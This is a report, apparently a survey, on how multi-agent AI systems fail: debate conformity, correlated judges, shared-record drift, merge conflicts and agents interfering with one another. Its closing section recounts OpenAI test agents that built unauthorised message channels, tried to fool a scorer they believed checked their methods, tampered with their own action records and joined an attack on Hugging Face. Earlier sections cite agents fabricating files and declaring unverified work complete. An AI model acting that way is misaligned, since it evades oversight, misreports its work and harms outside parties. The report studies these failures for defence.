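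Giving way to the majority can still be reasonable. Suppose an agent that is right 80% of the time thinks some code is correct, and six equally accurate agents with independent errors all think it is wrong. The odds that the lone agent is right are then 1 to 1,024, and it ought to change its mind. If the six are copies that always make the same mistakes as one another, their votes count as one, and the odds are even. So monoculture makes conformity more dangerous, because an agent that counts each vote separately will give six copies far too much weight. The experiments with scripted peers show how easily a model follows a group, but not how often following does harm, because the experimenters decided in advance that the group would be wrong.

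A single dissenter sometimes makes models less likely to conform. When Zhu and colleagues added a peer who gave a different wrong answer from the rest, the two most conformist model families stuck to their own answers much more often, even though the dissenter was also wrong. In a related test, they told a model that a user believed something false. The model went along with the user 25% of the time, but only 12% when they also named a second false answer. But Weng and colleagues found that one model, Qwen2 72B, made more errors when one of the six peers dissented (about 40%) than when all six agreed (about 30%). A company that plans to appoint an agent as devil's advocate should first test the idea on its own model.

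Asking an agent to check its answer again can also help one model and harm another. In the test with previously reliable peers, it reduced Llama 3 70B's errors from 44.4% to 22.8% but increased Qwen2 72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%, because Qwen often switched from its original answer to the majority's. A company also cannot rely on agents to report that they followed the group. When Weng and colleagues questioned models about answers they had changed, Llama's replies acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen's in 7 of 260.

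Newer small models still conform to their peers' wrong answers. *Silent Dissent* (October 2026) used questions that need an intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where a composer was born, for instance, a model first has to work out the country. It reports that when scripted peers pushed agents into a wrong final answer, probes of the models' internal activity could still detect the original intermediate step in all four models. The agents had changed their answers without losing the information behind the original ones. One of them, the small Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on only 8% of questions when its own earlier answer was still in its context, but on 89% when the experimenters hid it. If that holds for larger models, keeping each agent's first answer in its context would be an easy defence.

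### What happens when agents discuss their answers

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for a few rounds. The agents aren't scripted to give wrong answers, so debates are closer to what a company would run. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether pieces of code were correct. The models first voted without seeing one another's votes, then debated for three rounds. Shu used full test suites to determine the correct answers.

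On the 291 pieces of code that Shu could follow through every round, the judges were unanimous on 39.5% before the debate and 95.2% after one round. The majority's accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22 and no judge dissented on any of them, so disagreement could no longer be used to spot the errors.

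One judge correctly found a bug, then withdrew its finding, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". It gave no reason based on the code itself. When judges changed their verdicts after seeing the others', 96% of the changes were towards the majority.

This looks like pure conformity, but Shu also repeated the second vote under other conditions. These repeats used 280 pieces of code, and the judges had at first been unanimous on 43.2% of them.

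| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| Made-up random verdicts | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | about 90% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | about 94% |

Most of the agreement appeared even when the judges saw nothing from one another. Models from seven companies, each asked separately to think again, largely moved to the same verdict, which looks more like a shared habit than social pressure. Seeing other judges' verdicts mainly affected which way the judges changed their own. When Shu showed them made-up verdicts, nearly 90% of the changes followed the made-up majority. Sharing reasons, the intended purpose of a debate, added about four percentage points.

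*Who Convinced Whom* (2026) finds a much larger role for peer influence. In its experiments, 94% to 99% of groups that began divided were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% when agents only reconsidered alone. In Shu's experiment, reconsidering alone united about seven in ten divided panels. The tasks, models and number of rounds all differed, so the share of convergence that comes from peer influence remains uncertain. In both experiments, discussion mostly strengthened the view that was ahead at the start. In *Who Convinced Whom*, groups that initially split two to one and later became unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

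Shu's results have some limits. One judge's replies were often unreadable, and Shu dropped any piece of code that was missing a verdict. The dropped pieces were more often disputed, so the 291 that remained were easier than average. Repeating the analysis with the other six judges gave almost the same collapse in disagreement. The judges were mostly small or cheap models, and they varied widely in how often they changed their verdicts after seeing their peers' views. GPT-4o mini changed 24% of its verdicts and GLM-5-Turbo less than 1%. A company may therefore be able to reduce conformity considerably through its choice of model.

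How often a debate ends in a shared mistake depends heavily on the questions. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and by the third round they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 23.9% of them. Debate did not necessarily cause all of these errors, since the majority may have been wrong from the start. A common rule is to stop a debate once all agents agree. On the engineering questions in that experiment, 17.4% of the answers accepted under this rule were wrong.

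VentureBeat's sponsored article *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) reports a much higher figure, from debates among five agents run by Outshift. In three-quarters of them, all five agreed on the wrong outcome. Outshift, which sponsored the article, is a part of Cisco that offers tools for coordinating agents. The article doesn't say which models took part, what they discussed or how many debates there were. If Outshift chose problems that agents usually get wrong, 75% would be unremarkable. Whatever the true rate, the article usefully points out that a team that stops disagreeing early also uses less computing, so a company that watches only costs and error messages would think the system was working well.

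### When the judge has the same weaknesses as the worker

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or checks the output of other models. Companies use them because agents produce more work than people can read, but a judge can share the errors it is supposed to catch. Kim and colleagues measured this by using a strong model's answers as the answer key and marking other models against it. Each judge gave weaker models marks that were too high, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given. The inflation was often greatest for models from the judge's own company. Judges also gave stronger models marks that were too low, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

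Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and the judge answers the same questions and gets ten of those 20 wrong too. If they picked their wrong answers at random from three options, they would match on about three, and the judge would approve those three errors. At the 60% rate on the smaller leaderboard, they would match on six. Doubling the number of missed errors may be tolerable, but the company would also overestimate its agent, because it would use the judge's approvals to estimate the error rate.

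Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. Shu cites a 2026 study by Kohli whose title describes a panel as having nine judges but two effective votes. One standard formula for the effective number of votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and a thousand judges to fewer than 2.3.

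A supervising agent that assigns work and approves the results has the same difficulty, because its role doesn't give it any knowledge that the workers lack. It usually also sees what the workers concluded. In the billing example, a supervisor on the same model as the three reviewers could easily miss the clock change, and their three approvals would give it a reason not to look closely.

Letting a supervisor read the whole discussion and overrule the group isn't a safe answer either. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studies when a system should side with a minority against the majority. According to Shu's account of that work, a general-purpose language model that read the full debate was right in only 42.7% of the cases where it overturned the majority, and it made the system 1.37 percentage points less accurate than leaving the majority's answer alone. A separate program, trained to overturn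 a majority only on strong evidence, was right 81.2% of the time, so some minority opinions are worth adopting.

### Mixing models, blind votes and outside checks

There is some evidence that using different models reduces shared errors. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) treats a group of agents like a physical system in which neighbouring particles tend to line up. A small bias in each agent, combined with a tendency to conform, can lead the whole group to settle on the same biased answer. Mixing different agents made this less likely in theory and in experiments, and could improve decisions on realistic tasks.

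But a different model may also be worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that weaker agents could lower the performance of a mixed group, and that debate turned many correct answers into wrong ones. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank applicants. Employers hired better candidates when each used a recent model from a different company than when they picked from all the models at random, even though the recent models made more similar errors. Variety is therefore worth having among models of similar quality, but not if it means much lower accuracy. Variety also gives little protection once agents start to discuss, since Shu's seven judges came from seven companies and still became unanimous in one round.

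A blind vote preserves any disagreement among the agents. Each agent records its verdict before it sees any other, and the company keeps those first verdicts even if the agents later talk. In Shu's first round, the judges split four to three on 98 of the 600 pieces of code. The majority was right on 65.3% of those 98 and on 85.5% of the rest, so it is sensible to have a human review the close votes.

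However, a person who checked those 98 would find only about 34 of the panel's 107 mistakes. Sending every split verdict to a person would find more but take far more work. For the 291 pieces that Shu followed throughout, a person would have had to check 176 to find 16 errors. Engineers have used disagreement as a signal for decades where a safe fallback exists. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, without determining which program was right, and backup procedures took over.

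An outside check, such as running the code, doesn't depend on the agents' opinion. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of a partial test, which ran a fifth of the available test cases. In the blind round, this corrected two wrong decisions and overturned no correct ones. After the debate it changed nothing, because one vote can tip a panel of seven only when the others are almost evenly divided. So a company should run the tests before the agents confer. It would be better still to let a failed test block the change by itself instead of counting it as one vote, because the failure shows that the code is wrong however many judges approve of it. A pass is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the code works on the inputs tested.

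Someone still has to choose the right test. If the same model writes the booking code and its tests, it may well overlook the weekend when the clocks change in both. The company would do better to run the new code on last year's stays and compare the results with what the hotels billed, because those records include that weekend even if nobody thought to test it.

Voting works well when agents err independently and each is right more often than not. For example, an agent that reads the total from a scanned invoice may misread a digit on one attempt and not on the next, so a majority vote can correct the error even when every attempt comes from the same model. But voting can make accuracy worse when agents consistently misunderstand some kind of question. If each of five independent agents is right 40% of the time on such questions, their majority is right 31.7% of the time, and adding more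 agents lowers that figure further. This is one reason why accuracy doesn't always rise with the number of votes, a result that *POIROT* (2026) cites from earlier research.

Voting may also explain most of the apparent benefit of debate. *Minority Sentinel* reports that Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between agents that debated and agents that answered separately, when both groups combined their answers in the same way. Debate may still help with some tasks, and Shu notes research in which strong debaters led others to more truthful answers. For most routine decisions, though, a company could skip the debate and count the agents' separate answers with little loss of accuracy.

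Before relying on a vote, the company can measure how independent its agents' errors are. It could have each agent separately handle 200 old tickets with known answers, then count the tickets that a majority gets wrong. If there are 20, the vote is right about 90% of the time, whatever the formula for independent voters predicts. The company could also use those 20 tickets to find out what its agents misunderstand and write a specific check for it.

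## How agents interfere through shared files and systems

Handoffs and debates both involve messages, but agents can also disrupt one another's work through their shared environment alone. Suppose the software company buys one monthly allowance of calls to the vendor's model for all its agents. A few dozen productivity agents keep retrying a calendar search that fails each time. Their calls use up the allowance by the 25th, and the help-desk agent stops answering tickets, although the productivity agents never contacted it.

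### How an invented list became a record

In 2025, four agents spent days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up. They were part of the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. Each agent in the Village has its own computer, an email account and a persistent memory, made up of notes it writes for itself and rereads in later sessions. The agents also share a group chat, which was open to visitors at the time.

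Four agents, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, had chosen to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 had already invented a budget, and Sonnet negotiated with a venue before learning that the venue cost $7,500. Then o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people, which did not exist, and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title.

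All four agents then searched for the 93 names for four days, although several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and got a list of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet's version included three venues, and o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that each agent lost more than eight hours. The agents ran for two hours a day, so the search took up nearly all their running time.

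A related false belief lasted longer. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, quotes a message that an organiser called Adam sent ten days after the first corrections it mentions. By then the agents believed that they had lost responses to their sign-up form. Adam told them that this was wrong and that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". (Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's narrative, which carries a warning about possible errors, so the quoted messages are the firmer evidence.)

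Reid and colleagues, who retell the case in their 2026 document, say the corrections failed because every agent that came across the file treated its existence as proof that the list was real. They write that the shared file system spread the belief without any message, which is an overstatement, since o3 had told Sonnet about the list and all four agents used the same chat. Tekofsky blames the agents' readiness to agree with one another, and Adam blamed their memories. All three explanations may be right, but the accounts don't show which ones are.

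Each of them would help explain why a message in the chat achieved so little. It changed neither the file nor the notes that the agents read at the start of their next session. The software company would have the same trouble with the help-desk agent's invented rule that contractors keep their access for 90 days. A manager can delete the rule from the staff handbook, but it remains in the program that manages accounts and perhaps in several agents' notes. An agent that later notices the mismatch might try to fix it by putting the rule back in the handbook.

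The four agents used models from three companies, but this did not prevent the failure. A mistake by o3 was enough, because the other agents then worked from records of it.

Reid and colleagues call this shared-understanding drift. The records and terms that agents share move away from the facts, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has. Drift can start with an invented fact, but agents can also adapt to one another's reading of an instruction until they no longer interpret it as its writer intended. Reid and colleagues point out that existing tests of conformity measure how easily an agent gives up a right answer, but not how firmly it then holds on to the wrong one.

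As Tekofsky acknowledges, the case proves only that such behaviour can happen. Tekofsky also notes that the Village ran one copy of each model with one accumulated memory, so a fresh copy of o3 might have behaved differently. AI Digest eventually removed o3 after months of false information, and the later GPT-5.2 has not shown the same habit.

In June 2026, newer models organised another event. AI Digest's *Organise an event!*, again a summary by a model, mentions several cases of duplicated work but no imaginary contacts. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a one-page guide for helpers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash immediately announced the same file as its own work. In a second chat room, where the goal was to surprise one another, an agent stopped posting a numbered series of fragments. The other agents decided that the silence was intentional and began recording how long it lasted. They may have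 been playing, but agents can read an unintended meaning into a gap in a shared record in the same way.

### Source labels and outside checks

Reid and colleagues recommend labelling each shared file with who created it and on what evidence. Sonnet's file would then have carried a label such as "created by Sonnet at o3's request, no source", which would have distinguished it from a list Sonnet had found.

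The software should write these labels, because an agent can invent a source as easily as a list. According to the timeline, o3 reported hashes for files that didn't exist. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, so quoting one normally suggests that the file exists. Tekofsky adds that o3 habitually filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later lost track of it being fake. A label attached when o3 wrote the data would have preserved that information.

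Checking for dishonesty would miss many of these records. AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Agents also made false claims without expressing that intention.

A label has no effect if the other agents ignore it, as they ignored the people in the chat. It is more useful when a program acts on it. For instance, the company could set its mail software to block messages to addresses taken from a file with no recorded source.

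Checking the record against something outside it often takes even less work. Anyone who opened the file could have seen that it had no entries, despite the 93 in its name. According to the timeline, Opus opened the actual sign-up form two days before the event and found eight genuine responses, which took far less time than the agents had spent looking for lost sign-ups.

The check has to use a source that the agents cannot edit. If an agent checks the 90-day rule against the staff handbook, it will find the rule there, because another agent added it. The company would have to compare the handbook with the access policy that its managers approved, and keep that policy where agents can only read it. Some facts have no such source. If the only record of a decision is a productivity agent's notes of the meeting, someone who attended has to confirm what was decided.

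### Changes that merge and still fail

Agents can also damage a correct record by changing it at the same time. Suppose two agents open the same price list. One adds a column for room size, the other adds a column for breakfast, and each saves the whole file. Whichever saves second erases the other's column. Programmers call this a lost update. *Contract-Coding* (2026) describes how lost updates cause later errors when agents write code, because other parts of the program refer to something that is no longer there. The system it presents keeps both additions.

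Most programmers avoid lost updates with Git, a tool that records every version of a codebase. Each person or agent works on a separate copy, and Git then merges the changes. If two people or agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to choose between the two versions.

But Git compares text, not meaning. *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that separate copies keep agents from overwriting each other's work but don't make their changes compatible. Suppose one of the software company's coding agents changes the room-price function to return cents instead of dollars, while another is writing a new invoice page that uses the function and treats the result as dollars. The agents edit different files, both sets of tests pass, and Git merges the changes without reporting a conflict, but the invoice page then charges $20,000 for a $200 room.

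*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measures how well pairs of agents avoid such problems. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each task asks for two new features that can work together, which the researchers confirmed by writing code that includes both and passes all the tests. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so the agents have to coordinate.

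Each agent builds one feature in its own copy of the code. It can send messages to its partner but cannot see the partner's feature description or work. When both have finished, the experimenters merge the two sets of changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as different indentation. They then run the tests for both features. For comparison, they give both features to a single agent.

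Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent doing all the work. The paper's abstract gives a smaller average drop of 30%, presumably because that average includes weaker models whose success rates were already low when working alone and so had less room to fall.

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that fall comes from having more features that can fail, if each added agent brings another feature as in the main design. If features succeeded independently at the rate that gives 68.6% for two, three features would all succeed 56.8% of the time and four 47.1%. The measured rates are well below these, so coordination probably did get harder, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

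The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps messaging each other, which significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not significantly increase the share of tasks they completed. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also named specific files and line numbers more often. These messages helped the agents agree on where each would write but did not settle what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines successfully but never discussed the values that their two pieces of code had to share, and the merged program failed.

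Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one agent said it had added a check at lines 100 to 104, and its partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged code. The partner could not have verified the claim because it had no access to the other agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% failed because of poor communication, such as an unanswered question.

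A company can remove that last handicap by letting agents read one another's work in progress. Khatua and colleagues also chose overlapping features, which a sensible manager would try not to assign at the same time. Their 25% therefore measures how agents built on 2025 models cope with a difficult division of work.

The failures have continued in newer products. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (October 2026) describes a run in which Kimi Code, a commercial coding agent, assigned a program and its tests to different sub-agents without a complete description of how the parts should connect. In another run, four sub-agents wrote separate modules, and the main agent declared the job complete while known requirements were still unverified. The study also found agents changing the environment that others were using. If one agent upgrades a software library while another is running tests, the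 second may look for a fault in code that worked before the upgrade.

Developers mostly deal with this by keeping agents apart. Of the 14 who took part in *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 divided their code and tasks so agents would not touch one another's output. Two went further and let agents work at the same time only on different projects. One accepted the overlaps and sorted out the conflicts afterwards.

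### What locks and task ownership changed

Separating the work by hand is impractical with hundreds of agents. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had this problem when it used a large team of agents to build a web browser. At first, all the agents had equal rank, and each recorded what it was doing in a shared file. To prevent two agents from taking the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it, and no other agent could write to the file until it was unlocked.

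Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents sharing a file held locks too long, forgot to release them or changed the file without one. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three would have, because most were waiting. Lin then let agents read the file freely but rejected an agent's change if the file had been altered since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits.

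Anthropic used locks with more success. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Over about 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system's core for three kinds of processor. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. There was no orchestrator, and each agent decided what to do next (InfoQ, 2026).

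Neither company compared the two kinds of lock, but their designs suggest why one worked better. Every Cursor agent needed the same file, so one forgotten lock could hold up the whole team, whereas a forgotten lock on a single task blocks only that task. Carlini's agents also didn't have to notice collisions, because Git rejected the second claim.

Claiming a task does not reserve the code it will change, so agents can still make conflicting edits. Anthropic describes merge conflicts as frequent, although the agents could usually resolve them. Faults that involve two files are harder to find. According to UT Austin course slides on the experiment, comparing results with those of GCC, an established compiler, exposes errors in single files. Finding two files that work separately but fail together requires testing files in pairs. A hundred files make 4,950 pairs, so a company cannot expect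 to test them all every time an agent saves its work.

Cursor eventually gave each part of the project an owner. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a design in which a root planner is responsible for the whole project and passes parts of it to subplanners, which can divide them again. Each worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the code and sends a single report to the planner that assigned it. Workers don't communicate with one another. The system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour.

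Agents still collided after ownership was introduced. When Lin required the code to be completely correct before every commit, one small mistake could stop all progress. Workers left their own tasks to fix it, and many got in one another's way making the same repair. An agent that checked and merged everyone's changes became a bottleneck, so Lin removed it. He now accepts a small, steady rate of errors and suggests a clean-up before release. That is reasonable for an experimental browser that Cursor never meant outsiders to use. A company whose code sends bills to hotels could tolerate errors in a development copy but not in the system its customers use.

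The agents also competed for the resources of the computer they shared. Hundreds of them compiled code at once and overloaded the disk. Common programming tools use locks that work well for a single user but make many agents wait for each other. Giving each agent its own computer would solve most of these problems, but it would cost more.

These reports come from companies that sell coding agents, and neither includes a controlled comparison. Lin changed the prompts as well as the structure, and he considers the prompts more important than the model or the surrounding software. So it is hard to say how much of the improvement another company would get by copying only the planner and worker structure.

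Several research systems check for conflicts before agents start writing. In *AgentRoom* (2026), an agent claims a whole file and the others can see the claim. Its main tests had no semantic conflicts, whereas CodeCRDT, a system in which agents edit the same text simultaneously, reported them in 5% to 10% of cases. The two used different tests, so the comparison is rough. AgentRoom's claims are advisory, so an agent can ignore them. *ATM* (2026) proposes a stricter check that decides which planned changes can go ahead together, which must wait and which are blocked.

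Claiming files would not have prevented the $20,000 room charge, because the two agents edited different ones. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that agents should also declare what each action reads and assumes. If the invoice agent had declared that it relied on the price function and expected dollars, a program could have stopped the change to cents or sent it back for discussion. But an agent can only declare an assumption it recognises, and "prices are in dollars" can seem too obvious to write down.

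### Two agents correcting the same shortage

Agents can also interfere when they control the same quantity. For example, a booking site might have two capacity agents, installed by different teams. Every hour, each agent compares the number of servers running with the number the site needs, then adds or removes 1.2 times the difference to catch up quickly. In the table, a positive error means too few servers and a negative error means too many.

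| Round | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −20 | −140 |
| 2 | 4 | 196 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −274.4 |

When a site is 100 servers short, an agent working alone adds 120, removes 24 to correct the excess of 20, and soon settles. Each agent would therefore pass a test on its own. When both act at once, they add 240 servers. Each then detects an excess of 140 and removes 168, which leaves the site 196 short.

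If k agents act at the same time and each corrects a share g of the error, the next error is

(1 − kg) × the current error

The error shrinks only if the agents' total correction, kg, is between 0 and 2 times the error. One agent corrects by 1.2 times the error, so two correct by 2.4 times. A company could have each agent correct only 0.6 of the error. The total would then be 1.2 for two agents and 1.8 for three, which is safe, but a fourth would raise it to 2.4. The person who installs the fourth agent may not know that the other three exist.

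Timing matters as much as the size of the corrections. If the agents take turns and each checks the error again before acting, the error goes from 100 to −20 and then to 4, as it does with one agent. A joint test in which they happened to take turns would miss the problem. A lock can enforce turns, but each agent must hold it until its change has taken effect. If new servers need ten minutes to start and the second agent gets its turn after two minutes, it still sees a shortage of 100. Old readings can also make a single agent fail. If its readings are one round out of date, the error shrinks towards zero only when the agent corrects less than the full error each round, so a correction of 1.2 times the error would fail even without a second agent.

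A real site cannot have fewer than zero servers, and the company would presumably cap the number it rents, so the swings would eventually stop growing. The site would still alternate between outages and large bills. A language model also doesn't apply a fixed multiplier, and it might detect that more servers had appeared than it ordered. But it would have to compare its own orders with the total, and an agent whose job is to fix shortages may check only the shortage. A milder version of this happened at Cursor, where workers all responded to the same small error at once.

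The most dependable solution is to give the quantity a single owner. One capacity agent sets the number of servers, and the other can only send it requests. This works only if the owner controls everything that affects the shortage. If another agent can redirect visitors to a different data centre, it can create or remove a shortage without changing the number of servers. A list of who may edit which files won't show this overlap, so the company also needs a list of the quantities its agents try to control.

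### Targets that conflict

Two agents may control the same quantity but have different targets for it. Suppose a manufacturer's stock agent needs 100 parts to arrive every week, while its cash-flow agent cuts any order to the 80 parts that the weekly budget allows. The stock agent orders 100 parts and receives 80. It concludes that a fifth of every order goes missing, so it orders 125 the next week. The cash-flow agent cuts that to 80 as well. The stock agent now expects to receive only 64% of what it orders, so it orders 156. Its orders keep growing by a quarter each week and reach 931 parts in the eleventh week.

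Deliveries and spending stay the same, so a manager who watched only those would think the two agents had compromised. Then the cash-flow agent goes offline for an update, and the supplier receives an order for 931 parts.

Reid and colleagues (2025) note that business units naturally automate their work independently. These two agents could easily arise that way, with the warehouse writing one set of instructions and the finance department writing the other.

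Even if only one agent is responsible for the order, the company's managers still have to decide whether a shortage of parts or a shortage of cash is worse. A company that governs both agents can write that decision into their instructions, for example by setting the limit at 80 parts and having the stock agent report the remaining shortage to the production manager. The cash-flow agent should also record "reduced to stay within budget" on every order it trims, so that the stock agent has no reason to think parts are going missing and order more to replace them.

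## How separate agents come to act as a group

The stock agent and the cash-flow agent worked against each other without communicating. Agents that share a system can also find one another and cooperate on something nobody asked them to do. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 of how well its models could break into software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

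Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI tools. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

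OpenAI had more control over its agents than almost any company that deploys them. It had trained the models and ran both the tests and the computers. Even so, the agents formed a group that OpenAI had not planned.

### How isolated agents found one another

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string of text, which proves that it got in. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where they could see each other's activity. Any two agents could therefore affect each other, although OpenAI had given them no way to exchange messages. The hypothetical software company's six coding agents might well share a similar store.

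Agents began leaving notes in OpenAI's store in May, during training. One agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own.

OpenAI attributes some of its agents' unauthorised communication to training. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that they then began to collaborate through improvised channels too. Training sometimes rewarded them for using these channels. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A company that rents a model might not know that the model has learned to do this.

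On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. The first agents in the next round of tests started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the following day some were leaving messages again. The agents rebuilt the channel without their written record because they had the same tendencies as before and still shared a store. In the AI Village, by contrast, a false belief survived because it was written in files and notes.

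An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board at 23:00 on 8 July. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 did not realise that it had started the board and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

Most of the agents seem to have joined the board because their tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Difficulty may not explain all of the gap. Agents allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board, and an agent with an impossible task has no reason to stop early.

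### How the group divided its work

The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without using the flaws. They then assumed that the scoring program would read the record of each run and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their strings and passed. Instead, the group spent most of its later work trying to get past the supposed check. The mistake also gave the group its common goal, since agents with hundreds of different tasks were all trying to fool the same scorer.

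About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. The investigators call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The older agent sent it a file of notes on the work so far. PHASEONE[big] decided to delegate and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to PHASEONE[big].

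Despite those numbers, PHASEONE[big] had limited command over the other agents. It sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. The main leaders of the attack on Hugging Face were other agents, such as JAN183411, which had made an important breakthrough. PHASEONE[big] seemed to lose interest when the attack did not help its own project. Stopping one coordinator might therefore have made little difference.

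The events of 12 July don't settle the question. At about 01:30, many agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators may have caused this, but so may the loss of many ordinary members, or the fact that the attack had found little that the group could use.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim ownership of a file, post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or post VETO to object to a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only a file's owner could write to it. It looked at how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected, for which the owner later thanked it.

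Nothing enforced these rules, and they sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead because none had replied. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. Cursor's agents had the same problems with locks, although here no person had designed the rules.

New conventions spread when they solved a problem that many agents had. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox on the board never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent set one up because the main list had grown too long to read easily. It had probably not seen the first mailbox. Within a day, other agents were copying the idea.

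### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could succeed only if an agent risked failing its own task. For example, an agent might have to end its run to find out how the scoring worked, and only the other agents could then use the answer. PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters to look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

One agent had promised to take part but then tried to delay. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent reasoned that fairness required it to keep its word, and apparently went ahead. Another agent still had a very large budget, but agreed to sacrifice its run after others urged it to, because it thought its own chances were "maybe already near zero".

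Some agents called this altruism, but many volunteers thought they had little to lose. They believed they had already spoiled their own chances, because the scorer would see that they had obtained the string improperly. There was probably no such check, so some of them gave up runs that could have passed. Agent 49903, which had first proposed one kind of experiment, cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task greater than the benefit.

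After one agent tried a dangerous action at another's suggestion and never returned, others posted warnings so the group would not repeat the action. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions.

### Why so many joined the attack

On 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues used an AI tool to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time and label each agent's reason or reasons for joining.

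| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of work | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

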